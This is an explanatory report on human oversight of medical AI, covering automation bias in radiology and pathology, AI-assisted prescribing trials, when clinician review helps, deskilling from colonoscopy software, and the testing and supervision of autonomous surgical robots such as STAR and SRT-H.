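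Automation bias can also lead to too little care. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no warning. They looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

A trial with pathologists gives a better idea of the balance between help and harm, because it used a working system that was seldom wrong. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong output in 93 of the 120 (77.5%) and was correct in only 26 (21.7%). But the assistance did far more good than harm overall, because in 477 other cases a pathologist who had been wrong without the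 AI was right with it.

### Prescribing experiments in Wuhan

These studies measured accuracy, which only partly reflects overtreatment. Wang, Wei and Xue (2024), in *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, designed a task to measure unnecessary prescribing directly. Participants read a short exam-style case and chose one or two drugs from five. Only one was correct, so a second was always unnecessary. In their first experiment, 120 medical students chose before and after seeing ChatGPT's advice. About half changed their decisions, and unnecessary prescribing fell by up to 62%.

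The economists then repeated the task with practising doctors at a Wuhan hospital. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (2024), each doctor worked either with or without AI, under one of three pay schemes. The first paid 3 yuan per case whatever the doctor chose. The second paid 4 yuan for two drugs and 2 yuan for one. The third paid most for the one correct drug and less for adding another. Poor choices also reduced a donation to a charity for patients.

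Among 196 doctors in a study published in the *Journal of Health Economics* in 2025, an AI recommendation made doctors 25.7 to 28.4 percentage points more likely to prescribe the recommended drug, depending on how they were paid. The AI also reduced unnecessary prescribing by 10.9 to 25.7 points and raised the share of optimal choices by 9.8 to 13.3 points. Unnecessary prescribing fell most under flat pay. Paying doctors more for a second drug weakened this reduction but did not eliminate it.

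This is the best evidence here that AI advice can reduce overtreatment. However, the AI always recommended a single drug, so a doctor who followed it would never overprescribe. A system that lists every test worth considering might have the opposite effect. Everett and colleagues' model, for example, suggested seven next steps when the doctors had to give only three. The AI's influence was strongest in fields the doctors knew less well, where they would find mistakes hardest to recognise. The model had answered only about 74% of the question bank correctly. If doctors rely this much on advice of that quality, they might rely as much on an alert that a drug company helped write.

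### Does a human in the loop make a system safe?

Having a clinician make the final decision, known as having a human in the loop, is not enough to show that a system is safe, though manufacturers and hospitals often cite it as the reason. Safety also depends on how often the clinician rejects the software's mistakes. In the earlier screening example, the software raised 497 false alarms at setting A. If reviewers reject 70% of them, 149 healthy people go on to further tests they don't need. If reviewers come to defer to the software and reject only 40%, the number doubles to 298, even though the software, its threshold and the official procedure are the same.

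A clinician who reviews the AI's advice is in effect a second test, and the hospital has to measure how often the clinician is wrong. Radiologists in PRAIM and MASAI often overruled the software, but the doctors who could overrule the care-management algorithm hardly changed who got help.

Some evidence from ordinary practice is also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's assessment before seeing the patient. A computer program could barely distinguish their notes from those of specialists who had received no assessment, so the specialists were evidently not copying the chatbot. But the trial didn't test what they would have done with a wrong assessment, and the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the specialists would have done anyway.

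The claim is therefore false in general. A clinician's review makes a system safer only if the clinician catches a useful share of the system's errors, and the same clinician may do so in one setting but not in another.

### When review makes an accurate system worse

Some researchers worry about the opposite problem, that clinicians will overrule good advice. In a 2024 trial summarised in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with it scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) finds that doctors with AI fared better in later trials, outperforming doctors without it but still not necessarily beating the AI alone.

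The lung pathology trial fits this pattern. Its figures imply that the pathologists were right in about 91% of the assisted diagnoses and the AI in about 98%. The pathologists must therefore have rejected or ignored correct advice several times as often as they followed wrong advice.

In an experiment with professional radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar found that AI predictions did not improve performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and misjudged how the predictions related to what they already knew. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to give most cases to either a human or the AI alone. This favours using the AI to sort cases rather than having a clinician check every answer it gives.

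In the screening example, review could do harm by dismissing real cancers. Suppose careful reviewers, who reject 70% of the false alarms, also dismiss five of the 51 cancers that the software found, and deferential reviewers, who reject 40%, dismiss two. These losses are invented, but every reviewer dismisses some cancers along with the false alarms. The last two rows give the net benefit for two values of p, the lowest risk of cancer at which a woman would want the next test.

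| | No review | Careful review | Deferential review |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms that lead to further tests | 497 | 149 | 298 |
| Cancers found | 51 | 46 | 49 |
| Net benefit at p = 1%, in cancers per 10,000 people | 46.0 | 44.5 | 46.0 |
| Net benefit at p = 2%, in cancers per 10,000 people | 40.9 | 43.0 | 42.9 |

Careful review makes the outcome worse than no review when the next test is a second scan and p is 1%, but review is worthwhile when the next test is a biopsy and p is 2%. Reviewers who defer to the AI do almost as well as strict ones at 2%, because the extra cancers they keep make up for the extra false alarms. A hospital that counts only the false alarms its reviewers reject will overrate strict reviewers.

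The objection is stronger for narrow tasks with a clear answer, such as reading a slide, than for decisions about treatment. In the language-model trials, another clinician had already examined the patient and written up the relevant findings, so much of the work was done before the model started. The scoring also assumed that each case had the same best answer whoever the patient was. Agarwal and colleagues found that contextual information did improve the radiologists' performance. Clinicians can add most where they know something that the software doesn't, including what the patient wants.

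If the doctors in Wu and colleagues' trial had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 made during their conversations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the model. But in a clinic, adding every suggestion would also mean ordering more tests, and NOHARM barely penalises unnecessary ones.

### A rule for placing review

How much review a piece of advice needs depends on what will happen if someone follows it. For each use of a system, a hospital can ask whether the step can be undone, how bad the worst likely result would be if the advice is wrong, and whether well-informed patients in the same condition would choose differently.

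The software can act alone, with staff checking a random sample of cases, if staff can undo the step, a mistake would do little harm, and nearly every patient would make the same choice. If a mistake could cause serious or lasting harm, a clinician should record an opinion before seeing the AI's advice. If patients would make different choices from one another, the patient has to decide, after talking to a clinician who can explain the alternatives. For decisions in between, the software can sort cases or show its advice alongside them, as long as a clinician approves the next step.

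| Decision | Can it be undone? | Worst likely result of a mistake | Would patients choose differently? | Minimum review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a repeat blood test | Yes, by cancelling it | Inconvenience and worry | Rarely | The software acts alone, and staff check a sample |
| Clearing a screening mammogram | Only if someone looks again | A cancer found late | Rarely | The software sorts, and at least one radiologist reads |
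| Removing a small polyp during a colonoscopy | No | Bleeding or a perforated bowel, both uncommon | Sometimes, so the doctor asks beforehand | The doctor sees the video and the marks together |
| Taking a prostate biopsy | No | Infection, or the start of needless treatment | Often | A radiologist reads first, then sees the AI's marks, and the patient decides |
| Removing the prostate | No | Incontinence or impotence | Very often | A clinician gives an independent opinion, and the patient decides |

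The rule would be too lenient if a hospital judged each step on its own, so the second question must also cover the tests and treatment that usually follow. Withholding care counts as a step too. Ending a patient's nursing care on an algorithm's recommendation could do serious harm even though no one touches the patient, so a clinician needs to form their own opinion on that decision.

Emergencies are an exception, because a doctor treating sepsis can't always stop to write down an opinion. In these cases, it is safer to start with treatment the doctor can reduce or stop, and to review the advice again once the patient is stable. A surgeon supervising a robot may have even less time. The law may require more oversight than this rule does.

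Requiring independent opinions takes up time that clinicians could spend on other patients, and the evidence suggests that for some narrow tasks it will make the result less accurate. The argument for requiring them is that a single irreversible mistake can outweigh several small gains. This is a value judgement, and a hospital that disagrees could reasonably set a different rule.

### What reviewers need

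Reviewers need enough time to disagree with the AI. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors spent ten to twelve minutes on each case, with no other patients waiting. In the screening example, the software flags 548 people, so even five minutes per person would take about 46 hours. If the hospital provides only ten hours, reviewers have about a minute per person and will probably accept most of the software's advice. Wu and colleagues warn that time pressure and mental overload undermine human oversight, and that the problem may grow as systems improve, because rarer errors are harder to notice.

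Clinicians reviewing the AI's advice need evidence that doesn't come from the software. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treat the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent, although both come from the same image. Suppose a woman's odds of cancer are 1 to 99, and a radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by ten. The odds are now 10 to 99, a chance of about 9%. The software then marks the same shadow. If the radiologist treats the mark as a second clue of equal strength, the odds become 100 to 99, or about 50%, although the mark has added very little information. An earlier scan or a physical examination could provide a separate clue. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to an AI when its answer is harder to check.

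Explanations from the software are a poor substitute. According to RSNA, Dratsch suggested reducing automation bias by, among other things, showing how probable each output is, teaching users how the system reaches its outputs and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Showing probabilities may help, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations, much as the citations did in Chanda and colleagues' study.

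A reviewer also needs the authority to stop the next step, as MASAI's radiologists had. If a flag automatically books a biopsy and only a committee can cancel it, a radiologist who disagrees cannot stop it in time.

Overriding the AI should not be riskier for the clinician than agreeing with it. If a radiologist dismisses a mark that turns out to be cancer, the AI's correct mark is on record. If the radiologist accepts a false alarm, the patient has a benign biopsy and is probably relieved. When a hospital investigates only wrong dismissals, its staff learn to agree with the AI, and making them feel more accountable would then push them further towards agreeing. The hospital should review wrong agreements as carefully as wrong dismissals, and it should not set targets for how often staff follow the AI. This advice rests on reasoning about incentives, because the experiments described here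 did not test how penalties for wrongly overriding the AI affect clinicians.

### Practice without the software

Reviewers can only catch errors if they can still do the task themselves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software's introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), though the true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

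The software may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that the extra workload could explain the result. Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for polyps. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for every factor that might have affected the result.

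Budzyń and colleagues also report that the detection rate with AI was 25.3% in the months after its introduction, lower than the unaided rate before. Software that helps doctors find polyps should have raised the rate, so a change in the patients or the workload may have lowered both the aided and unaided rates after the introduction. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that exposure to AI had weakened the doctors' unaided performance, and that many trials may have overstated the software's benefit by comparing it with unaided performance weakened in the same way. Zhou replies that one would have to check, trial by trial, whether the doctors in the unaided group had used AI before.

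Even if the software did cause the fall, the harm to patients is uncertain. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the doctors probably missed mostly less dangerous growths. Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may have paid less attention on days without the software, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

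Regular practice without the tool is still a sensible precaution, but it may not be enough. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, and their detection rate still fell. A hospital should therefore also measure each doctor's unaided results, over enough cases to be meaningful, and tell the doctor if those results get worse. For radiologists, it could mix old scans with known outcomes into sessions without AI, which would test their skill without putting patients at risk.

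## Testing a surgical robot that acts on its own

A radiologist who doubts an AI's finding can ask for another scan before anyone treats the patient, but a surgeon who sees a robot about to cut the wrong duct may have only a second or two to stop it. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* (Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the American surgical society SAGES, points out that AI used during an operation guides irreversible actions and leaves no time to cross-check bad advice. Human review therefore protects patients less during surgery than in radiology, so developers have to find more of a robot's errors before it is used on patients.

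### From plastic bowel to randomised trial

Since 2009, surgeons have had a framework for testing new operations in stages, called IDEAL (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment, Long-term study). *The IDEAL framework for surgical robotics* (Marcus, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) extends it to robots and begins with a stage 0 for work before the first patient.

| Test | IDEAL stage | Question it answers | What it can't show |
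|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation and plastic models | 0 | Does the robot carry out its plan, even when someone moves the target? | How real tissue tears, stretches and varies |
| Excised animal tissue | 0 | Can it handle real tissue that differs from one animal to the next? | Bleeding, breathing and healing |
| Live animals | 0 | Can it cope with a moving, bleeding body, and does the wound heal? | Human anatomy and disease, and rare failures |
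| First patients | 1 and 2a | Is it feasible and reasonably safe in a few selected people, and what needs changing? | Whether it is better than a surgeon |
| More patients and hospitals | 2b | Do other teams get similar results, and how long do they take to learn? | Whether the robot or the choice of patients explains the results |
| Comparative trial | 3 | Do patients do better than with the best current treatment? | Very rare or very late harms |
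| Long-term monitoring | 4 | Which late or rare problems appear, and do surgeons start using it for other things? | Often, whether the robot caused them |

A robot can move backwards through these stages. If it fails in live animals because their breathing moves the bowel, its developers can go back to testing it on a plastic bowel on a moving platform. A software update may also require a return to an earlier stage, because the previous results came from a robot that behaved differently. The IDEAL Collaboration's *The IDEAL Robotics Colloquium* (2024) argues that AI and growing autonomy make one-off evaluation redundant, and that testing will have to be continuous.

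Manufacturers often stop partway through the stages of evaluation. *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms* found that researchers had evaluated most surgeon-controlled robots only up to stage 2b. The exception was Intuitive's range, which includes the widely used da Vinci robot and had been on sale for more than twenty years.

### STAR and the pigs' bowels

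The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sews two cut ends of bowel together, a procedure called an anastomosis. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes tests in which STAR operated on four live pigs through small incisions.

A surgeon first cut the bowel, hung the two ends in position with threads and put fluorescent markers on the corners. STAR's cameras followed the markers, and a neural network detected the pause at the end of each breath. During a pause, the system built a three-dimensional map of the bowel and made two stitching plans, one with stitches 3 mm apart and the other with extra stitches at the corners. It checked each plan for likely collisions between the tool and the tissue, and a human operator chose one.

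STAR then placed the stitches one by one. It timed each approach to arrive during a pause in breathing. The pause lasted about 1.1 seconds, and firing the needle took half a second. A human assistant cleared the loose thread, and STAR pulled the stitch tight. If a new image showed that a marker had moved more than 3 mm, the system advised the operator to make a new plan. When a stitch missed, the operator adjusted the robot's position and had it try again.

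The researchers also compared STAR with surgeons on plastic bowel.

| Test | Who sewed | Extra attempts per stitch | Variation in stitch spacing | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowel | STAR | 0.17 | 26% | 55 minutes |
| Plastic bowel | Surgeons using a da Vinci robot | 0.44 | 41% | 32 minutes |
| Plastic bowel | Surgeons using hand-held instruments | 1.03 | 45% | 51 minutes |
| Live pigs | STAR, four pigs | 0.34 | Not measured | 62 minutes |
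| Live pigs | Surgeon using hand-held instruments, one pig | 0.43 | Not measured | 26 minutes |

On plastic bowel, STAR's stitches were clearly more even than the surgeons'. It placed 83% of them correctly at the first attempt, the figure often quoted for its autonomy, but only 66% in live pigs, where swelling, air leaks and the animals' different sizes made stitching harder. The operator also had more to do in the live tests, fine-tuning the robot's starting position and approving each firing of the needle.

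All four pigs survived the planned week, and their wounds healed much like the one a surgeon had sewn in another pig. The researchers then removed the joined bowel and raised the pressure inside it to a maximum of 1.2 psi. Two of STAR's four joins held at that pressure, as did the surgeon's, but the other two gave way at 0.23 and 0.12 psi. Saeidi and colleagues report STAR's average, 0.69 psi, and call it consistent with their earlier work on open surgery. With so few animals, nobody can tell whether the weak joins were due to chance or a fault in the robot's technique, but they are a reason to doubt that uniform stitches guarantee a strong join.

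*The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* describes STAR as the most advanced preclinical example of autonomous assistance, and says its spacing was more consistent than that of expert surgeons in four pigs. The spacing measurements came from the plastic models, because the researchers could not measure spacing in the pigs after a week of healing.

### SRT-H and the missing parts of the operation

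STAR follows rules that engineers wrote for one task, whereas SRT-H (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer) learned by imitating people. It runs on a da Vinci robot with extra cameras on its wrists. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the system on part of a cholecystectomy (gallbladder removal). The robot has to place clips on the duct and the artery that connect the gallbladder to the body, then cut between the clips.

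The training data came from 34 excised pig gallbladders. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, people operated the robot for about 17 hours while the system recorded video and the movements of the robot's arms. Annotators labelled each short sequence with the step it showed, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. The operators also deliberately put the robot into bad positions, such as by missing a grasp, and then showed how to recover.

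SRT-H has two models. Every three seconds, the first model, the planner, processes the five latest images from the main camera and outputs the next step in words, a correction such as "move right arm to the right", and a signal for whether to use the step or the correction. The second model turns the chosen instruction into about two seconds of movement. The planner's choice of step was correct 97% of the time, but its choice of correction was correct only 70% of the time. A wrong correction doesn't necessarily ruin the operation, because the planner issues a new instruction three seconds later.

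SRT-H then completed all 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders it had not seen before. It corrected itself about six times per gallbladder, and nobody took over the controls. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that SRT-H also coped when the researchers changed its starting position or used dye to imitate blood. In a preliminary comparison, SRT-H was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon.

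The project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), limits the robot's work to the clipping and cutting portions of gallbladder removal. In a complete operation, a surgeon also has to enter the abdomen, free the duct and artery from the tissue around them, separate the gallbladder from the liver and take it out. ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* nevertheless says that SRT-H "removed gallbladders from pig cadavers". Axel Krieger, one of the senior researchers, encouraged this reading by telling *The Guardian* that the team had done "really a full procedure", although his team names a complete autonomous operation as a future aim.

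"Zero help" is also too strong, because people reloaded the clips and changed the instruments, though a nurse or assistant normally does those jobs. The use of excised gallbladders is a more important limitation, because they don't bleed or move with breathing, and a wrong cut can't harm the animal. The extra wrist cameras are also too bulky for the small openings surgeons use in patients.

### Live animals since December 2025

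On 24 December 2025, the Chinese company Shanghai MicroPort MedBot had its Toumai robot operate on the bile duct of a live 30 kg pig. Firstpost's *China’s AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* (2026) reports that the robot completed 88% of the steps at the first attempt and corrected the rest during the operation. The article says the operation was free of "any human control", but contradicts this by saying the robot carried out "nearly the entire procedure", and it doesn't explain what people did in the remainder. The Daily Tribune's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention* traces the account to a company statement. The trial suggests that tasks like SRT-H's may be possible in a living body, but nobody outside the company can judge how well the operation went until MedBot publishes its methods and details of the pig's recovery.

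The evidence for ARISE, an autonomous eye-surgery robot, is more substantial. A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation developed it, according to China Daily's *Chinese researchers develop eye surgery robot* (2026). The robot injects drugs under the retina or into its veins. Depth is hard to judge inside an eye, so ARISE combines several camera views, corrects for shifts between them, and merges the result with readings from other sensors, weighting each by its reliability. Bian and colleagues tested three types of injection. All 20 injections of each type succeeded in excised pig eyes, as did all 16 of each type in live animals. Positioning errors were about 80% smaller than in manual surgery and 55% smaller than when a surgeon controlled a robot remotely.

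A successful injection here means that the needle reached its target. Patients also want the retina to stay attached and their sight to improve, and checking those outcomes takes months of follow-up.

Other groups are testing similar systems. The Chinese University of Hong Kong reports that its AI system held back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels in a live animal. The test doesn't show that the system could combine these separate tasks into an operation. Johns Hopkins University has built a robot that places a needle in blocked retinal veins by itself, according to ICT&health's *Autonomous robot takes a step towards high precision eye surgery* (2026).

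Some of the newest robotic operations involve no autonomy. *Ultra–Long-Distance Robotic-Assisted Subretinal Injection for Submacular Hemorrhage* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot-assisted eye injection in one patient, performed between two centres about 4,000 km apart. *Chinese humanoid robot used in landmark surgery* notes that people also controlled the two humanoid robots that removed a gallbladder from a live animal in San Diego. These tests can show that a link and a machine work, but they provide no evidence about a robot's own decisions.

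### How much eight out of eight proves

Eight successes in eight trials sounds like a perfect record, but a fairly unreliable robot could achieve it by luck. If a robot fails in a share f of operations, its chance of eight successes in a row is (1 − f)⁸. The highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − f)⁸ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 0.31

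SRT-H's true failure rate on such tissue could therefore be as high as 31%. The same calculation gives a bound for the other systems.

| System and test | Successes | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| MedBot, operation on a live pig | 1 of 1 | 95% |
| STAR, joins completed in live pigs | 4 of 4 | 53% |
| SRT-H, clipping and cutting on excised tissue | 8 of 8 | 31% |
| ARISE, one type of injection in live animals | 16 of 16 | 17% |
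| ARISE, all three types in live animals | 48 of 48 | 6% |

The last row assumes that the three types of injection are equally difficult and that each injection is an independent test. If several injections went into the same eye, the 48 successes are weaker evidence than they appear.

The definition of success matters as much as the number of trials. STAR's operator corrected between four and eleven stitches in each pig, so STAR would have failed in all four pigs by SRT-H's standard of no human intervention. Researchers should decide before a test whether a takeover, in which a surgeon resumes control, counts as a failure. They should report takeovers and self-corrections either way, because a robot that constantly recovers from small mistakes may eventually make one it can't undo.

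Showing that a robot fails less than 1% of the time takes far more trials. The number n has to be large enough that a robot with a 1% failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1, or 299 trials without a failure

One failure raises the requirement from 299 trials to 473. Even a robot that fails only once in 1,000 operations has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299, so its developer may need more than 299 trials.

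Even a 1% rate of serious failure may be too high. American surgeons remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, so that rate would mean 7,000 injured patients. A commonly quoted rate for bile duct injury in keyhole gallbladder surgery is about 0.3%. Showing that a robot does better than that would take 998 operations without an injury. Comparing the robot directly with surgeons would take more, because a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the injury rate, from 0.3% to 0.6%, would need about 7,800 patients in each group. Few developers could run a trial that large before sale, so long-term monitoring has to look for the rarest injuries.

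Guzman and colleagues propose that makers of the highest-risk surgical systems run clinical trials with a minimum number of procedures, but they do not specify the number. These calculations suggest that a regulator or hospital can set it by deciding which failure rate would be unacceptable and working back to the number of operations.

### Seventeen steps in a row

Long operations add a further problem, because every step has to succeed. If each of SRT-H's 17 steps worked 99% of the time and the steps failed independently, the whole sequence would succeed only 84% of the time:

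0.99¹⁷ = 0.843

For the whole sequence to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.94% of the time, so reporting success per step can make an unreliable robot look nearly perfect. That rate allows roughly one failure in 1,700 steps, and SRT-H's eight trials contained only 136.

Steps in a real operation don't fail independently, because scarred or unusual anatomy may cause trouble at several steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the success rate for the whole sequence could be anywhere from 83%, if no two failures fell in the same operation, to 99%, if the steps all failed in the same operations. When failures cluster, more operations succeed overall, but a few patients have very bad results. Researchers should deliberately include patients with difficult anatomy and report their results separately, as they would for a subgroup in a test of diagnostic software.

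These bounds don't carry over from one stage of testing to the next. Running SRT-H on 299 excised gallbladders could show that it fails less than 1% of the time on such organs, but not how often it fails when an artery bleeds over the camera.

### Faster recovery and worse survival

A robot can also pass every technical test and still leave patients worse off, because the easiest results to measure are proxies for the ones that matter. The clearest warning comes from human-controlled surgery for early cervical cancer. The operation, a radical hysterectomy, removes the womb and the tissue around it. Early studies found that women lost less blood and went home sooner when surgeons operated through small incisions instead of one large one, and many hospitals switched.

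The LACC trial tested the switch by randomly assigning 631 women to one method or the other. Pedro Ramirez and his colleagues published the results in 2018, and Ramirez later helped lead the IDEAL work on robots.

| Result | Small incisions | Open surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after 3 years | 93.8% | 99.0% |
| Alive without a recurrence after 4.5 years | 86.0% | 96.5% |

The trial's safety committee stopped recruitment early because of the deaths. In the final analysis, published in 2024, 90.6% of the women in the small-incision group were alive after 4.5 years, compared with 96.2% in the open group. A separate analysis found that quality of life after surgery was similar in the two groups, so the advantage in recovery was also smaller than surgeons had hoped. A trial that measured only blood loss, complications and days in hospital would not have detected the difference in survival.

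LACC is weaker evidence about robotic surgery than about small-incision surgery in general, because surgeons used a robot in only about 16% of its small-incision operations, too few to judge separately. In an American study of 2,461 women, published alongside LACC, surgeons used a robot in about 80% of the small-incision operations. Four-year mortality was 9.1% after small-incision surgery and 5.3% after open surgery. That study was not randomised, but its result agrees with LACC's.

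In February 2019, the FDA warned that nobody had established the safety and effectiveness of robotic devices for preventing or treating cancer, including in mastectomy. It had generally judged these robots by complications in the first 30 days, but said that for cancer it would expect evidence on recurrence and survival over much longer periods. The warning concerned surgeon-controlled robots and did not claim that robotic surgery was worse for every cancer. In rectal cancer, the ROLARR trial found no significant advantage for robots over ordinary keyhole surgery. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Health technology assessment of surgical robots*, note that hospitals kept adopting robots anyway, and that most studies still measure only short-term results.

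An older trial found a similar problem with a robot that cut bone by itself. Honl and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned 154 people to a hip replacement by hand or with ROBODOC, the forerunner of TSolution One. As expected from its precision, the robot left patients' legs more equal in length. But surgeons had to abandon it in 13 of 74 operations, and the new hip later dislocated in 11 of the 61 patients whose robotic operation was completed, compared with 3 of the 80 whose surgeons worked by hand. The machine is now more than twenty years old, so these rates don't apply to current robots, but the trial still shows that a precise cut doesn't guarantee a hip that works.

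Comparative trials can also favour an autonomous robot. According to *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, the water-jet robot AquaBeam was the first robot the FDA cleared for autonomous tissue removal. In the WATER trial, published in 2018, researchers randomly assigned 181 men with benign prostate enlargement to AquaBeam or the standard operation. Urinary symptoms improved about equally in both groups after six months. The complications that the trial counted affected 26% of the AquaBeam group and 42% of the standard group. The trial's main measure was the men's own rating of their symptoms, which is close to their reason for having the operation.

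The experimental systems will need comparable endpoints. Trials of STAR should count leaks and repeat operations in patients, since stitch spacing is only a guide to these outcomes. Trials of SRT-H should count bile duct injuries, and trials of ARISE should measure sight a year after surgery. A trial of a robot that removes cancer has to follow patients long enough for recurrences to appear.

A trial that compares a robot with a surgeon also can't show whether patients needed the operation. Men whose prostate cancer would never have harmed them have needless surgery in both groups, and the robot can get better results by operating more neatly. Where leaving the disease untreated is reasonable, researchers need a third group whose doctors monitor the disease instead of operating, as doctors did for one group in the ProtecT trial.

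## Supervising a robot during an operation

Trials can estimate how often a robot fails, but the surgeon in charge has to notice and respond when it fails on a patient. Surgeons approve the robot's plan, check that its map matches the patient, set protected zones and authorise irreversible steps. They also watch the robot while it works, and can stop it, take over, or finish the operation by hand.

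Suppose a surgeon is supervising a future robot that can clip and cut the duct and artery during a patient's gallbladder removal, as SRT-H did on excised organs.

### Approving the plan and checking the map

The plan specifies which tubes the robot will clip, where it will cut and how close it may come to the main bile duct. Even a precise plan can be wrong, for example if inflammation has changed the anatomy since the scan. If the robot offers a single plan and a button to accept it, automation bias makes approval a weak check. Surgeons have to think harder when they have to make a choice. For example, STAR's operator chose between two stitching plans, and with AquaBeam the surgeon defines the treatment boundaries. The gallbladder surgeon could also mark the cuts before seeing the robot's plan. The surgeon's approval of a plan doesn't extend what the patient has consented to.

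The team should agree beforehand what to do if the robot fails. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* recommends a briefing before every robotic operation that covers emergency conversion, faulty instruments and the patient's particular risks.

The surgeon then has to align the scan with the patient's body, a process called registration. In a common method, the surgeon touches several landmarks with a tracked probe, and the software finds the rotation (R) and shift (t) that best match them to the same landmarks on the scan. Any point p on the scan then has a position q in the operating room:

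q = Rp + t

A close match at the landmarks doesn't guarantee accuracy at the target. If the rotation is wrong by one degree, a point 20 mm from the centre of rotation is misplaced by about 0.3 mm, but a point 100 mm away is misplaced by about 1.7 mm. The surgeon should therefore touch the probe to another landmark near the target, one that the software didn't use for the match. If the screen shows the probe 3 mm from that landmark, the surgeon needs to repeat the registration. The surgeon also needs to repeat it if someone moves the patient or knocks a tracking marker.

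### How a protected zone works and fails

A protected zone is a region of the body that the software prevents the robot's instruments from entering. A clinician or a program outlines the structure to protect on the scan, and registration maps the outline onto the patient. The software adds a margin around the outline, and the margin's outer edge becomes the zone's boundary.

During the operation, the software repeatedly calculates the distance d between the instrument's tip and the boundary. In one simple design, the robot moves at its normal speed until it is within a set distance D, then slows down:

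speed towards the boundary = normal speed × d/D

If the normal speed is 5 mm a second and D is 10 mm, the instrument approaches at 2 mm a second when it is 4 mm from the boundary. At the boundary it can't go any further forward, though it can still move sideways or back. When a surgeon is guiding the instrument, the robot can push back against the surgeon's hand. Level 1 robots with virtual fixtures restrain movement in this way.

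The software protects a set of coordinates, but the tissue may have moved away from them. Suppose the boundary of the protected zone is 3 mm from an artery, and an assistant pulls on the gallbladder and shifts the artery 5 mm towards the instrument. The artery now extends 2 mm beyond the boundary, so the robot could cut it without entering the zone. A 5 mm registration error in the same direction would be just as dangerous, even if no tissue had moved. In both cases the screen could look normal. An error in the other direction could stop the surgeon from reaching a bleeding vessel, so surgeons need a way to override the zone.

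Bone causes fewer of these problems because it keeps its shape and a tracker attached to it lets the map follow its movements. For soft organs, the software has to keep updating the map, which is why STAR tracked markers on the bowel. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* lists AI models that label safe and dangerous areas in gallbladder operations. A zone based on live video could move with the tissue, but it would be only as reliable as the model's recognition of the anatomy, which scarring or bleeding could impair. No zone protects a structure that nobody has marked, such as an extra duct that didn't show up on the scan.

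### Authorising steps and keeping watch

The two cuts are the steps in the gallbladder operation that cannot be undone, so the robot should pause for approval before each one and show the surgeon exactly what lies between the blades. The approval should lapse if the tissue moves before the robot acts. The main risk of pausing before all 17 of SRT-H's steps is that a surgeon who has approved a dozen harmless ones will approve the next without looking. The added delay would be small, at 85 seconds if each approval takes five.

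Between approvals, the surgeon needs what psychologists call situation awareness. *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up* divides it into perception, understanding and projection. In this operation, the surgeon has to see the scissors moving, recognise that the tube ahead is the main bile duct, and predict that the scissors will reach it in two seconds. Projection gives the surgeon time to act, so the screen should show the robot's next movement in advance. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* argues that clinicians can work safely with a robot only if they understand its state, its limits and what it is about to do.

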